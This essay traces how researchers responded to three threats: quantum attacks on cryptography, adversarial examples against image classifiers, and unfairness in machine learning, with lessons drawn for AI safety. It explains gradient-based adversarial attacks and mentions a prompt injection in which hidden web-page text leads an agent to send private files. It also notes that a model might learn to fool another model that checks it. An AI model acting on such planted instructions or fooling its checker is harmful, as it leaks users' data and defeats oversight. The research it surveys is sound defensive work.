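Cryptographers design methods for keeping messages secret and for proving who sent them. In 1994 they learned that a quantum computer, which nobody had yet built, could break methods that the internet was coming to rely on. By 2024 they had standard replacements, and no quantum computer was yet large enough to break the older methods. This is the strongest case of a field acting before any harm, although the work took 30 years and most organizations have yet to finish switching.

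### What Shor's algorithm would break

Public-key encryption lets strangers send each other secret messages. The receiver publishes one key, which anyone can use to lock a message, and keeps a second key that unlocks it. In RSA, the best-known method, the public key contains the product of two very large prime numbers, and anyone who finds the primes can work out the private key. A computer can multiply the primes in an instant, but no published method lets an ordinary computer recover them in a practical time from a product 2,048 binary digits long.

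Peter Shor, a mathematician at Bell Labs, showed how a quantum computer could do it. His method turns the search for the primes into a search for a repeating pattern. To factor 15, for example:

1. Choose a smaller number, such as 7.
2. Take the powers of 7 and keep only the remainder after dividing each by 15. The remainders are 7, 4, 13 and 1, and then they repeat, so the period is 4.
3. Raise 7 to half the period. 7² is 49, which leaves a remainder of 4.
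4. Subtract 1 from that remainder and add 1 to it. The results, 3 and 5, are the primes.

With larger numbers, the last step usually gives two numbers that each share a prime factor with the original, and an ordinary computer can quickly find that factor. If the first choice fails, one tries another. The hard part is finding the period, which is far too long to work out by listing remainders. A quantum computer can hold all the powers in one combined state and make the wrong answers mostly cancel out, so a measurement reveals the period.

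A similar method breaks the other common public-key systems, including elliptic-curve systems. *NIST PQC The Road Ahead* (Moody, 2023) lists the public-key standards of NIST, the American standards agency, and marks them all as vulnerable. Ciphers in which both sides already share a key would be weakened much less. The main quantum attack on them reduces 2^128 guesses to about 2^64, and doubling the key length restores the original margin.

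### From theory to standards

Some methods that resist Shor's algorithm are older than the algorithm. Robert McEliece published one in 1978, but its keys were inconveniently large and few people used it. The first workshop on *post-quantum cryptography*, the design of methods that can withstand quantum computers, met in Leuven, Belgium, in 2006. In 2015 the National Security Agency (NSA), which protects the American government's secrets, announced plans to switch to such methods. NIST called for proposals the next year.

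NIST accepted 69 entries, published them and invited everyone to attack them. Entrust's *How to Migrate Your Platform for Post-Quantum Cryptography* (2026) names the three standards that NIST finished in August 2024: ML-KEM, which two computers use to agree on a secret key, and ML-DSA and SLH-DSA, which produce digital signatures.

By the strict definition, the quantum threat is still not concrete. A group at IBM first ran Shor's algorithm in 2001, to factor the number 15, and nobody has yet used it on a key in actual use. So the whole field has been working from theory, which we would not expect from Yudkowsky's account of experts who wait for each other. But theory alone seems to have attracted only a small group. Research surged around 2016, 22 years after Shor's result, when the NSA had become a likely customer and NIST was holding a contest.

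### The slow retirement of SHA-1

Cryptographers faced an earlier test with hash functions. A hash function turns a file of any length into a short fingerprint, and a digital signature is computed from the fingerprint rather than from the whole file. Two files with the same fingerprint are called a *collision*. If an attacker can make a collision between a harmless file and a harmful one, somebody may sign the harmless file, and the attacker can then attach that signature to the harmful one.

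SHA-1, once the most widely used hash function, produces 160-bit fingerprints. Finding a collision, meaning two inputs with the same fingerprint, should take about 2^80 tries by chance. In 2004 Xiaoyun Wang and colleagues produced collisions in MD5, an older function. In 2005 Wang, Yiqun Lisa Yin and Hongbo Yu described an attack on SHA-1 that needed about 2^69 steps, roughly 2,000 times fewer. That was still too many for almost anyone, but NIST held a workshop on the problem the same year. NIST opened a public competition for a new function, SHA-3, in 2007, chose the winner in 2012 and published the standard in 2015.

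Users took much longer than researchers to respond, even though they didn't need to wait for SHA-3. NIST had published SHA-2 in 2002, and these attacks did not break it. The main web browsers didn't stop trusting SHA-1 certificates, the files that prove a website's identity, until 2017. That February, researchers at Google and at CWI, a Dutch research institute, published the first actual SHA-1 collision. NIST has asked everyone to stop using SHA-1 by the end of 2030.

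| Date | Quantum attack on public keys | Collisions in SHA-1 |
|---|---|---|
| First description | 1994 | 2005 |
| Working demonstration | None on a key in use | 2017 |
| Public harm | None known | None known |
| Research surge | About 2016 | About 2005 |
| Fix in general use | Not yet, by late 2026 | About 2017 on the web |

MD5 did cause harm. In 2012 researchers discovered Flame, a program that spied on computers in the Middle East and spread by posing as an update from Microsoft. Its makers had used an MD5 collision to forge the company's signature. Wang's group had demonstrated collisions eight years earlier, but one of Microsoft's certificate services still relied on MD5. The research had come in time to prevent the harm, but Microsoft had not acted on it everywhere.

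### Why cryptographers could start early

Cryptographers can say exactly what counts as failure. A signature scheme fails if somebody without the private key can forge a signature in fewer steps than the designers promised. They can also describe the attacker precisely, because they can work out from quantum theory what a quantum computer could do before anyone builds one. Shor's algorithm gave researchers the kind of concrete design that Hanson thinks engineers need, so they could check every proposed scheme against it on paper.

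A precise definition also makes many disputes easy to settle. In July 2026, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described an AI-discovered attack on HAWK, a proposed post-quantum signature scheme, and another on a shortened version of AES, the most widely used shared-key cipher. A blog post, *some notes about anthropics new results* (2026), pointed out that anyone could check the HAWK attack by running the code for a few hours on a weaker version of the scheme and seeing whether it recovered the keys. The AES attack was only a speedup, which is harder to verify. Even a computer-checked proof helps only if people have stated the theorem correctly.

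A cryptographer can also make a career from breaking a respected scheme, whereas a researcher who found another buffer overflow had little to publish. In 2022 Ward Beullens broke Rainbow, a finalist in NIST's contest, in a weekend on a laptop. A few months later Wouter Castryck and Thomas Decru broke another candidate, SIKE, in about an hour on a single processor core, and their paper won a best paper award at Eurocrypt, one of the field's main conferences. Both schemes had survived years of public study, and NIST's open contest gave researchers a reason to attack them before they were widely used.

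The pivot penalty for changing subject was probably small too, because a cryptographer who moves from RSA to post-quantum schemes keeps most of their skills, colleagues and conferences.

Governments had a reason to pay early because a spy can record an encrypted message now and read it once a quantum computer exists. The mathematician Michele Mosca expressed this as a rule. Let *x* be the number of years a secret must last, *y* the number of years needed to switch to new methods, and *z* the number of years until a large quantum computer exists. If *x* + *y* > *z*, some secrets will come out too soon. If a secret must last 20 years and the switch takes 10, the switch has to start 30 years before the computer exists. The NSA guards long-lived secrets and would bear much of the loss itself, unlike the software sellers in Anderson's account.

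### Deployment behind research

Web encryption shows how much this threat of recording matters. According to GeekRadar's *Cloudflare is speeding up its post-quantum upgrade. Website identity is next* (2026), 73% of human connections to Cloudflare, a company that relays traffic for many websites, now use post-quantum methods to agree on a key. The same connections still use older methods to prove the website's identity. Upgrading those seemed less urgent because a forger would need a quantum computer at the time of the visit, and recorded traffic would not help. Post-quantum signatures are also larger, so a browser must receive more data before a page can load.

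A few companies that could update software for millions of people at once also account for much of the 73%. Website owners have to upgrade their own servers, and GeekRadar's *Cloudflare has two post-quantum charts. Only one counts requests* (2026) reported that only about 15% of Cloudflare's customers' servers used the new key agreement in September. The 15% is a share of servers and the 73% is a share of connections, so they can be compared only roughly. As with memory-safe languages, old systems are the slowest to change.

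Official deadlines left plenty of time, with the last coming 41 years after Shor's result. *Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography Standards* (Moody, Perlner and colleagues, 2026) set out NIST's final timetable in October 2026. According to *NIST IR 8547 Final* (Ivezic, 2026), NIST will discourage RSA and elliptic curves at every key size after 2030. *NIST to Disallow Quantum-Vulnerable Cryptography After 2035* (EconoTimes, 2026) reported that NIST's standards will forbid them after 2035.

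### The lattice results of November 2026

The security of ML-KEM and ML-DSA depends on the difficulty of certain problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in hundreds of dimensions. On 30 November 2026 Anthropic published results from an AI model, including a new quantum attack on some of these problems.

CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), by a panel of cryptographers who saw the results before publication, concluded that the attack does not come close to breaking either standard. The new attack would need far more than 2^1000 quantum operations to break even the smallest versions. Older attacks need far less computation, and they are still far from practical.

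The attack matters because its running time grows much more slowly than researchers had expected. These schemes use *structured* lattices, made of *k* components of size *n*, and for a fixed *k* the running time grows roughly as *n* raised to a multiple of log *n*. If the multiple were 1 and nothing else mattered, doubling *n* from 256 to 512 would raise the running time from 2^64 steps to only 2^81, whereas a running time of 2^*n* would rise from 2^256 to 2^512. But ML-KEM and ML-DSA keep *n* at 256 and gain security by adding components, which makes the new attack much slower.

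The panel expected people to improve the attack soon, and said the important question was whether improvements would make real systems easier to break. It still recommended continuing the switch, because a quantum computer could break the old systems with far less effort. It also asked NIST to standardize schemes that rest on different mathematics, and asked everyone to build systems that can quickly swap one scheme for another. Anthropic found no better attack on *unstructured* lattices, which the panel took as meaningful evidence that schemes using them are secure.

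### Unpublished weaknesses in older methods

Two days later, American officials announced a separate problem. Matishak and Martin (2026) reported in *Feds* that AI companies had privately told the government about discoveries affecting some cryptography already in use. The officials saw no "immediate and widespread threat", but the NSA urged operators of the most sensitive government networks to speed up their move to post-quantum methods.

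On 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI said in a joint statement (Anthropic, 2026) that researchers at both companies had separately found the weaknesses while testing unreleased models. The weaknesses lie in the underlying mathematics, do not affect NIST's post-quantum standards and are unrelated to the lattice papers. The companies did not name the algorithms or publish their methods.

*NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026) quotes Cloudflare's chief executive, Matthew Prince, who told people after a briefing to assume that anything using RSA or elliptic curves was at risk. That advice may be deliberately cautious. Matishak and Martin noted that the NSA's guidance still allows larger RSA keys as a stopgap, which would be strange if the discoveries had broken RSA completely.

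Organizations responded quickly. Anthropic and OpenAI moved up their own switch, which had been several years away, to the first half of 2027. Cloudflare (2026) brought its deadline forward from 2029 to 2027. NIST (2026) asked organizations to "aggressively accelerate" their plans, little more than five weeks after publishing its final timetable. These are promises so far, but they support the optimists' view that people hurry once a problem appears in existing systems. Organizations could hurry because the replacement was ready. Cryptographers had designed it to resist attacks by quantum computers, and it turned out to protect against a different danger that few of them had planned for.

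Secrecy has also suspended the open checking the field normally relies on. Soghoian (2026), in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, complained that the experts who could explain the discoveries were staying quiet, and that panic is an expensive way to upgrade computer systems. Publishing the details now could help attackers, but without those details most organizations can't tell which systems to fix first.

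### What AI safety shares with cryptography

Like cryptographers, AI safety researchers started from theory and get attention for breaking things. Companies pay outsiders to look for jailbreaks, and people who find them eagerly publish them. Machine learning researchers can study many failures of current models and still publish at their usual conferences.

The biggest difference from cryptography is that AI safety has no precise definition of failure, a point Shah raised against Christiano. One forged signature proves that a signature scheme is broken, but when a model lies in a test, people still argue about whether the test resembles the real danger. AI safety researchers also can't specify the attacker, because no theory predicts what a much more capable AI system could do the way quantum theory predicts what a quantum computer could do.

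This makes an open contest like NIST's hard to copy in AI safety. The field has had prize competitions, but none in which entrants publish complete methods, rivals attack them for years and governments then require the winner. Even if a standards body organized one, a method could survive every attack on today's models and still fail on later models. For some narrower problems, such as keeping intruders from stealing a model, researchers can define failure well enough for a contest to work.

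AI safety also has no close equivalent of the recorded message. A developer can't take back a published model, so a method of misuse someone discovers in 2030 will work on models released today. That is a reason to release models carefully, but it doesn't give a powerful customer a reason to fund alignment research decades in advance, the way old secrets gave the NSA a reason to fund cryptography.

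Cryptographers also had a lot of time. If somebody had built a large quantum computer in 2010, the field would have had a few workshops and no standard, despite 16 years of warning. Researchers who responded at the same pace to an AI danger ten years away would finish too late.

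## Adversarial examples: whether a surge of research solves the problem

An adversarial example is an input that somebody has altered slightly to make a model get it wrong. In a well-known demonstration, a model that recognizes a photo of a cat labels it guacamole after changes to the pixels that people can't see. Researchers can define this reliability problem almost as precisely as cryptographers define a forged signature. They have published thousands of papers on it since 2013, although the flaw had done little harm. Nobody has solved it, so researchers can evidently turn to a concrete problem in large numbers without removing its cause.

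### How an attacker finds the changes

Developers train an image classifier by adjusting its internal numbers, or weights, to reduce the *loss*, a measure of how wrong its answers are. At each step they calculate a gradient, which gives the direction to move each weight. An attacker can keep the weights fixed, calculate the gradient for the image's pixels instead, and change the pixels to increase the loss.

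Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, gave a version that takes a single step:

η = ε × sign(∇ₓ J(θ, x, y))

Here x is the image, y its correct label, θ the weights and J the loss. ∇ₓ is the gradient with respect to the pixels, and "sign" keeps only whether each entry is positive or negative. The attacker adds η to the image, which moves every pixel by the maximum allowed amount, ε, in whichever direction raises the loss. A common choice for ε is 8/255, or eight steps on a brightness scale from 0 to 255.

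A linear classifier shows why such small changes are enough. It multiplies each pixel by a weight, adds up the results, and labels the image "cat" if the total is above zero. Suppose an image has 10,000 pixels, every weight is either 0.02 or −0.02, and a photo of a cat scores 1. The attacker lowers each pixel that has a positive weight by 0.01 and raises each of the others by 0.01. Each change lowers the score by 0.01 × 0.02 = 0.0002, so together they lower it by 2, and the cat now scores −1. Random changes of the same size would mostly cancel out and typically move the score by only about 0.02.

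Changing every pixel by ε can move a linear classifier's score by as much as ε × m × n, where m is the average size of a weight and n is the number of pixels, so the same change per pixel can move the score further in a larger image. Goodfellow and colleagues tried such changes on a simple classifier that told handwritten 3s from 7s. Its error rate rose from 1.6% to 99%, though people could still read the digits. They argued that neural networks have the same weakness because they respond to small changes in a nearly linear way.

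Stronger attacks change the image in many small steps. The attacker recalculates the gradient after each step and keeps the total change to each pixel's value within ε.

### From spam filters to image classifiers

*Wild Patterns* (Biggio and Roli, 2017) traces research on adversarial examples to 2004. That year Nilesh Dalvi and colleagues, soon followed by Daniel Lowd and Christopher Meek, showed that a few well-chosen changes could get an email past a linear spam filter while keeping it readable. Many papers instead date the subject to 2013, when Christian Szegedy and colleagues showed that invisible changes to an image could fool a leading classifier. Battista Biggio and colleagues published related attacks the same year.

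Spammers used similar tricks to get past email filters, misspelling words that the filters checked for and adding words common in ordinary email. In 2005 they started putting their messages in attached pictures, which text filters couldn't read. Filter makers added software that read text in pictures, and spammers covered the pictures in random specks so the software would misread them.

| Date | Spam filters | Image classifiers |
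|---|---|---|
| First description | 2004 | 2013 |
| Working demonstration | 2004 | 2013 |
| Public harm | 2006 at the latest | Little known |
| Research surge | None on this scale | About 2016 |
| Fix in general use | None that lasts | None |

Spam was a public nuisance, but it attracted only a modest research community, which had a workshop at a leading machine learning conference in 2007 and a special issue of a journal. The surge came roughly three years after the demonstrations on image classifiers, which had harmed almost nobody. One likely reason is that most of machine learning was then adopting neural networks, and the flaw was in those networks. Biggio and Roli complain that the newcomers rediscovered much of what earlier researchers knew.

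Nicholas Carlini, a computer security researcher, kept a public list of papers on adversarial examples. Carlini (2018), a reading guide last updated in November 2019, put the list at more than 1,000 papers. It had 13,697 entries when it stopped in September 2025, according to Waseda University's *New pages*. A research group at the university, in Tokyo, then trained a classifier on those entries to continue the list automatically, and had listed 2,806 more papers by 1 September 2026. The classifier also includes papers on related subjects, such as tampering with a model's training data, so the group's count is only roughly comparable with Carlini's.

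Neither figure is a share of the field, but by a rough test, machine learning did turn to adversarial examples. Very few people wrote about them in 2013. If the subject had only kept pace with the leading AI conferences, which grew about tenfold between 2014 and 2024, it would probably produce a few hundred papers a year at most, instead of well over two thousand.

### Defences that hid the gradient

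Many of these researchers proposed defences, and others soon broke a large number of them. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, tested nine defences from that year's ICLR conference that were meant to withstand an attacker who knows everything about the model. Seven relied on making the gradient useless, whether or not their designers intended it.

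Some defences, for instance, cleaned up each image before classifying it, using a step whose gradient nobody can calculate. The usual attack needs that gradient, so it fails, but altered images that fool the classifier still exist. Because a cleaned image looks much like the original, Athalye and colleagues could calculate the gradient as if the cleaning step did nothing, and the attack worked again. They defeated six of the seven defences completely and one partially. The critics' objection about surface fixes applies almost literally to these defences, which only made the altered images harder to find.

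The other two defences used *adversarial training*, in which developers create adversarial examples during training and teach the model to label them correctly. Goodfellow and colleagues had tried a simple form of it in 2014. Athalye and colleagues found no hidden gradients in either defence, but both gave only partial protection. One model still labelled 47% of images correctly under attack, and the other labelled 15% correctly under an attack that made smaller changes to the images.

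Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, took 13 more defences from three leading conferences and broke all of them. Most of the defences had not made their models any more robust. In 2017 almost nobody tested a new defence with *adaptive* attacks, which are designed for that particular defence. By 2018 a third of papers did so, and by 2020 nearly all did, but their attacks were too weak. The designers of 12 defences accepted the results, and those of the other didn't reply. Tramèr and colleagues chose the 13 to illustrate different ideas, so their result is not a failure rate for all defences.

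Carlini worried most about how familiar the failures were. In *Are adversarial example defenses improving?* (2020), he wrote that many of the papers contained long arguments that their defences were not just hiding the gradient, when in every case they were. He later described a defence from a top security conference. In the defence's own test, the model's accuracy under attack appeared to rise to 100%. He changed one character in the code, which reversed the direction of the attack, and the accuracy fell to 5%.

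### Carlini's verdict and the best scores

Critics of a field can always find bad papers, so the best results are a fairer test. RobustBench, a public leaderboard, runs a standard set of attacks on published models. Its main test uses CIFAR-10, a collection of 60,000 tiny photos in ten classes, and allows the attacker to change each pixel by up to 8/255. An ordinary model labels about 95% of the unaltered photos correctly and none of the altered ones. The best scores on altered photos have risen as follows:

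| Published | Best accuracy under attack |
|---|---|
| 2018 | 44.0% |
| 2019 | 59.5% |
| October 2020 | 65.9% |
| March 2021 | 66.6% |
| 2023 | 71.1% |
| 2024 | 73.7% |

The 2024 model was still first in April 2026. The score rose by about 22 points in the two and a half years to October 2020, and by only 8 points in the five and a half years after that. Much of the later gain came from larger networks and more data. The leading model uses adversarial training, as the best model of 2018 did, but it also trains on 300 million computer-generated images.

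In a talk to alignment researchers, *Some Lessons from Adversarial Machine Learning*, Carlini said the early scores had made him fairly optimistic, because extrapolating from them gave something like 90% by the time of the talk. Instead, he said, his field had written over nine thousand papers in ten years and made "very limited progress" on one small problem. *Position* (Rando, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), which Carlini co-wrote, still calls the problem largely unsolved.

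Going from 0% to 74% is a real improvement, but the best model still gets more than a quarter of the altered photos wrong, while people would label nearly all of them correctly. The score also covers only one kind of change. Athalye and colleagues noted that a model trained to resist that kind gets limited protection against changes measured in other ways.

The result also bears on Christiano's view that researchers usually solve a clean algorithmic problem, or prove it impossible, within ten years. This problem has an exact limit on the attacker and a clear measure of success, yet 13 years after Szegedy's paper researchers have neither solved it nor proved it impossible. Christiano could fairly reply that he said "usually", or that the problem is less clean than it looks. Nobody has a formal definition of a cat, so a model has to learn what cats look like from examples. The designer of a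 classifier also has to work with photos as they are, whereas a cryptographer can choose the mathematics of a signature scheme to make forgery hard.

### Why so many researchers chose this problem

Carlini told alignment researchers that no attacker was going to make a classifier mistake a cat for guacamole, and that this was "not a real threat". He thought adversarial examples mattered because they pointed to something fundamental about machine learning models. That is a good scientific reason to study them, but they were also very convenient to study and easy for researchers to switch to. CIFAR-10 is free, and a student can train a model on it with one good computer. Attacking the model takes nearly the same code as training it, and the result is a single number that anyone can compare with earlier ones.

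The version of the problem that was convenient to study differed from the one real attackers pose. In *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) argued that most papers on defences studied "abstract, toy games" unrelated to any specific security concern. Ian Goodfellow, who had helped popularize the subject in 2014, was a co-author.

One of their examples is a person who illegally streams a pay-per-view boxing match and wants to get past software that recognizes the broadcast. The person can crop the picture or film a television screen, because viewers will tolerate the result. A defence against changes of up to 8/255 per pixel stops neither method. "Any change that leaves the match worth watching" is very hard to define, and researchers mostly studied the per-pixel limit, which is easy to define. Rando and colleagues defend that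 limit as a test that any robust model must pass, even though passing it would not be enough to show that a model is robust.

Companies, meanwhile, were more concerned about other threats. For *Adversarial Machine Learning*, Siva Kumar, Nyström and colleagues (2020) interviewed staff at 28 organizations, most of them in security-sensitive fields such as finance and health care. Of the 25 that gave a clear answer, 22 did not secure their machine learning systems against attack, and only six of the 28 were ready to assign staff to the problem. One security analyst said that the main threats were fraudulent emails and malicious software, and that attacks on machine learning looked "futuristic". Some organizations assumed that the big companies supplying their tools had dealt with such attacks.

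When Siva Kumar and colleagues asked organizations which attack would hurt them most, two chose adversarial examples and ten chose *poisoning*, in which an attacker tampers with the data a model learns from. They suspect the reason was Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that users taught to post offensive messages in 2016. If so, companies were worrying about a failure another company had suffered in public, while researchers worked on what they could easily measure. *Comparative Insights on Adversarial Machine Learning from Industry and Academia* (2026) cites a similar finding by Boenisch and colleagues, who interviewed 72 people and concluded that practitioners knew little about these threats because making the product work came first.

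The rewards within the field also favoured weak tests. Carlini pointed out that somebody who spends six months on a defence and then breaks it has nothing to publish, because conferences rarely accept negative results. Each of the main conferences was receiving 50 to 100 papers on defences, far more than the few experts could review, so some papers with broken defences were accepted by luck. Reviewers also tended to reject papers on modest defences against a limited attacker and to prefer sweeping claims, which were usually wrong.

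Few defences against adversarial examples have had the scrutiny that NIST's contest gave to post-quantum schemes. *AutoAdvExBench* (2025) found 1,652 papers that appeared to be about defences, and counted just over 30 published defences, about 2%, that later work had shown to be ineffective. The other 98% may not work either, since most of them have probably never faced a determined attack by anyone except their designers.

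Attack papers in general are plentiful. *AI Security Research Should Better Incentivize Defense Research* (2026) found that, among studies cited in surveys of AI security, papers on attacks have outnumbered those on defences since about 2016, with the widest gap in 2021. But breaking an ordinary model is easier than spending weeks working out why someone else's defence fails, and either can lead to a paper.

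### What the effort produced

The field did learn how to test its own work. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, set out shared guidelines for testing defences and kept them open to revision. Tramèr and colleagues could get the code for every defence they studied. RobustBench now reports robust accuracy below 1% for several published defences that once looked strong. In his talk, Carlini said he could tell within two days whether a defence for an image classifier worked. The field is much better placed now that it can recognize failed defences, though this doesn't solve the problem.

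Researchers also developed *certified* defences, which come with a mathematical proof that no change below a certain size can alter the model's answer. In one common method, the model classifies many copies of an image, each with different random noise added, and gives the most common answer. A small change to the original image can alter the answer for only a limited share of the copies, so if the most common answer leads by enough, no small change can overturn it. Athalye and colleagues did not test certified defences, so the failures they found are not evidence against these proofs.

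The guarantees are still narrow, and the defences that provide them reduce accuracy. *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023), from the research group FAR.AI, describes DensePure, a leading certified defence at the time. On ImageNet, a large photo collection, DensePure guaranteed correct answers for 77.8% of images against very small changes. The figure fell to 54.6% for changes three times as large, which people still couldn't see. DensePure labelled 84% of unaltered images correctly, compared with 91% for the best ordinary model. A company that adopted it would therefore have accepted more everyday mistakes for protection against an attack it had probably never seen.

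Models do not always become robust on their own as they grow more capable, although some people in AI safety had assumed they would. FAR.AI's best evidence that they do not came from KataGo, a program that plays the board game Go better than any human. Researchers trained an opponent specifically to beat KataGo, with less than 14% of the computing power that KataGo's training took, and it won 97% of its games against a superhuman version. Greater ability does sometimes help, as when image classifiers become more robust after first training on more varied data.

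### Language models

Many of the same researchers now study language models and have kept their habits of testing. Waseda University's list for August 2026 includes dozens of papers on chatbots, AI agents and robots that take instructions in words. Attacks on these systems can do real damage. For instance, hidden instructions on a web page can get an AI agent to send someone's private files to a stranger. So the field has moved closer to the security problems that Gilmer and colleagues wanted it to study.

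The field has also lost the clear score that made earlier work easy to compare. Rando and colleagues argue that the new problems are harder to define, solve and evaluate. Researchers can check whether a model has labelled a picture of a cat as guacamole, but they have no formal definition of a harmful answer and often use another model to judge. There is also no natural limit on what an attacker may type. Companies also change their models without announcing it, so a result from one month may not hold the next.

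Rando and colleagues accept that newer models are harder to attack in ordinary cases, and that the extra protections companies have added clearly help their users. But they find that the worst case has barely improved, and that a determined attacker can still get harmful answers from most models. They warn that another decade of work may bring no meaningful progress. They also report the more hopeful view of others, that research looks slower only because researchers have moved from toy problems to real ones.

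Adam Gleave, one of the optimists from the 2019 interviews, asked Carlini after his talk whether text might be easier to defend than images. Carlini thought it might, because there are far fewer ways to vary a sentence than a picture. His main concern was that nobody would be able to tell whether a defence had worked. He could check a defence for an image classifier in two days, but he did not think anyone knew how to do the same for a language model.

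FAR.AI, which Gleave co-founded, estimated in 2023 that there was a 20% chance somebody would solve the problem before AI transforms the world, a 45% chance somebody would solve it only afterwards, and a 35% chance nobody ever would. Its bar for a solution was low, since it would have accepted limited or temporary losses as long as attackers couldn't cause a catastrophe. Many plans for aligning AI use one model to train or check another, and they could fail if the second model learned to fool the first. FAR.AI therefore preferred to look for plans that would still work if every model remained easy to fool. Carlini similarly advised alignment researchers to choose problems they could solve without first solving adversarial examples.

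## Fairness in machine learning: whether a field takes up the whole problem

A machine learning model can be accurate overall and still make far more mistakes about one group of people than about another. Overall accuracy doesn't reveal this, so this kind of unfairness is a reliability problem. It was Shah's main example of researchers responding to a visible flaw. Critics within fairness research say that their field, like research on adversarial examples, has mostly studied the version of the problem that is easiest to measure. Researchers also worked on the problem in the 1960s and 1970s, then dropped it.

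### Fair tests, 1966 to 1976

The US Civil Rights Act of 1964 outlawed discrimination by larger employers and by institutions that receive federal money, including universities. Both relied on standardized tests, and people soon asked whether the tests discriminated too. *50 Years of Test (Un)fairness* (Hutchinson and Mitchell, 2018) traces the research that followed.

In 1966 T. Anne Cleary, of the Educational Testing Service, called a test biased if its predictions for a group were consistently too high or too low. She compared scores on the SAT, a college entrance test, with students' later grades at three colleges and found little sign of bias. Other researchers objected that a test could pass Cleary's check and still lead to different kinds of mistakes about different groups. In 1973 Nancy Cole proposed that selection by a fair test should accept the same share of capable people from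 every group. That year Robert Linn described, but did not endorse, a different rule requiring that the same share of those accepted from each group go on to succeed.

Machine learning researchers now use both rules. They call Cole's rule "equality of opportunity", after a 2016 paper by Moritz Hardt and colleagues, and Linn's rule "predictive parity". Richard Darlington proved in 1971 that several definitions of a fair test conflict unless the test predicts perfectly or the outcome it predicts is unrelated to group membership.

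The *Journal of Educational Measurement* devoted an issue to the subject in March 1976, after which research on mathematical definitions of a fair test seems to have stopped. Cole later wrote that this research had produced no generally agreed way to tell whether a test was fair. Researchers could prove mathematically that two definitions conflicted, but choosing between them meant deciding how much equal opportunity matters compared with accurate selection. Hutchinson and Mitchell also think researchers had become too focused on identifying fairness unambiguously and had lost touch with what courts and politicians needed.

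Political backlash is a less likely explanation. Opponents of "preferential treatment" for minorities campaigned in the 1980s, after the research had stopped. The public was still interested when researchers left. In 1974 the NAACP, a civil rights organization, demanded a halt to tests that had not been corrected for cultural bias, and American courts heard many cases about unfair tests in the 1980s. Public concern may therefore not keep a field working on a problem that researchers see no way to solve.

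One narrower line of work did last. Test makers still look for individual questions that people of equal ability answer correctly at different rates depending on their group. They can't observe ability directly, so they usually estimate it from each person's total score. As a result, the check can miss a test that is unfair throughout. If every question put one group at the same disadvantage, that group's total scores would fall too, and no single question would stand out.

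### COMPAS and the return of the problem

In 1996, Batya Friedman and Helen Nissenbaum described bias in computer systems. Their examples included an airline booking system that tended to show travel agents its owners' flights first. Hutchinson and Mitchell date the start of fairness research in machine learning to 2011, and the first workshop on the subject, FAT/ML, met in 2014.

In May 2016 the news organization ProPublica published an investigation of COMPAS, a program that estimates how likely a defendant is to commit another crime. Judges in parts of the United States use such scores when deciding bail, parole or sentences. ProPublica compared defendants' scores in Broward County, Florida, with their records over the next two years. Among people who did not reoffend, COMPAS had rated black defendants as high risk nearly twice as often as white defendants. Northpointe, which made COMPAS,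 replied that the program was fair because a high-risk rating was about equally likely to be right for either race.

Both descriptions of the data were accurate. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, showed that they are connected by a formula:

FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

- FPR, the false positive rate, is the share of people who do not reoffend but get a high-risk rating.
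- p, the base rate, is the share of the group that reoffends.
- PPV, the positive predictive value, is the share of high-risk ratings that turn out to be right.
- FNR, the false negative rate or miss rate, is the share of reoffenders who get a low-risk rating.

Suppose a program has a PPV of 0.7 and a miss rate of 0.3 for each of two groups of 1,000 people. In group A, 500 people reoffend, and the program identifies 350 of them. Those 350 are 70% of its high-risk ratings, so it gave 500 such ratings, 150 of them wrong. Group A's false positive rate is 150 out of the 500 people who didn't reoffend, or 30%. In group B, 300 people reoffend. The program identifies 210 of them and gives 300 high-risk ratings, 90 of them wrong, so the false positive rate is 90 out of the 700 who didn't reoffend, or about 13%.

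A high-risk rating is equally reliable in both groups, but people who will not reoffend are more than twice as likely to get one if they are in group A. Northpointe's measure would therefore show no bias, while ProPublica's would show a lot. The program could lower group A's false positive rate to 13% without changing its PPV, but it would then miss 70% of the group's reoffenders instead of 30%. For any useful program, the conflict disappears only if the base rates are equal or no high-risk rating is wrong. Darlington had found nearly the same exceptions.

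In the Broward County data, 51% of black defendants and 39% of white defendants reoffended. With the example's PPV and miss rate, those base rates would give false positive rates of about 31% and 19%. The real disparity was larger, partly because COMPAS's miss rate was nearly twice as high for white defendants.

The base rates may be unfair, since they reflect only the offences that police and courts record. If the police watch black neighbourhoods more closely, more of the offences there will enter the data, and the formula cannot correct for that.

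### Why researchers joined in

The first version of Chouldechova's *Fair prediction with disparate impact* appeared in October 2016, five months after ProPublica's article. Jon Kleinberg and colleagues, and Sam Corbett-Davies and colleagues, found closely related conflicts at about the same time.

The problem was attractive to work on. ProPublica had published its data, the proof needed only a few lines of algebra, and the result mattered for decisions about people's freedom. Machine learning researchers could also contribute using their usual methods, so the pivot penalty was probably small.

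Conflicting definitions of fairness seem to have helped end the research of the 1970s, but in 2016 they attracted researchers. One likely reason is that two sides were arguing in public about software that courts already used, and the formula explained why they disagreed. Machine learning was also growing quickly and had many more researchers looking for problems to work on.

Much of this work repeated what test researchers had found 40 years earlier, just as newcomers to adversarial examples repeated earlier work on spam filters. Early research on a problem is less useful if the people who later take up the problem don't know about that research.

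### How large the surge was

| Date | Event | Years since 1996 |
|---|---|---|
| First description | Friedman and Nissenbaum, 1996 | 0 |
| Working demonstration | Their examples of biased systems, 1996 | 0 |
| Public harm | The COMPAS investigation, 2016 | 20 |
| Research surge | About 2016 to 2018 | 20 to 22 |
| Fix in general use | None by late 2026 | 30 so far |

Starting from Cleary's work on tests would add 30 years to each lag.

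The date of the surge is approximate. *A Systematic Literature Review on Equity and Technology in HCI and Fairness* (2025) found fewer than five papers a year on equity before 2018 at the conferences and journals it covered. But the main conference on fairness, FAT*, first met in 2018, so there were few specialist venues to count before then.

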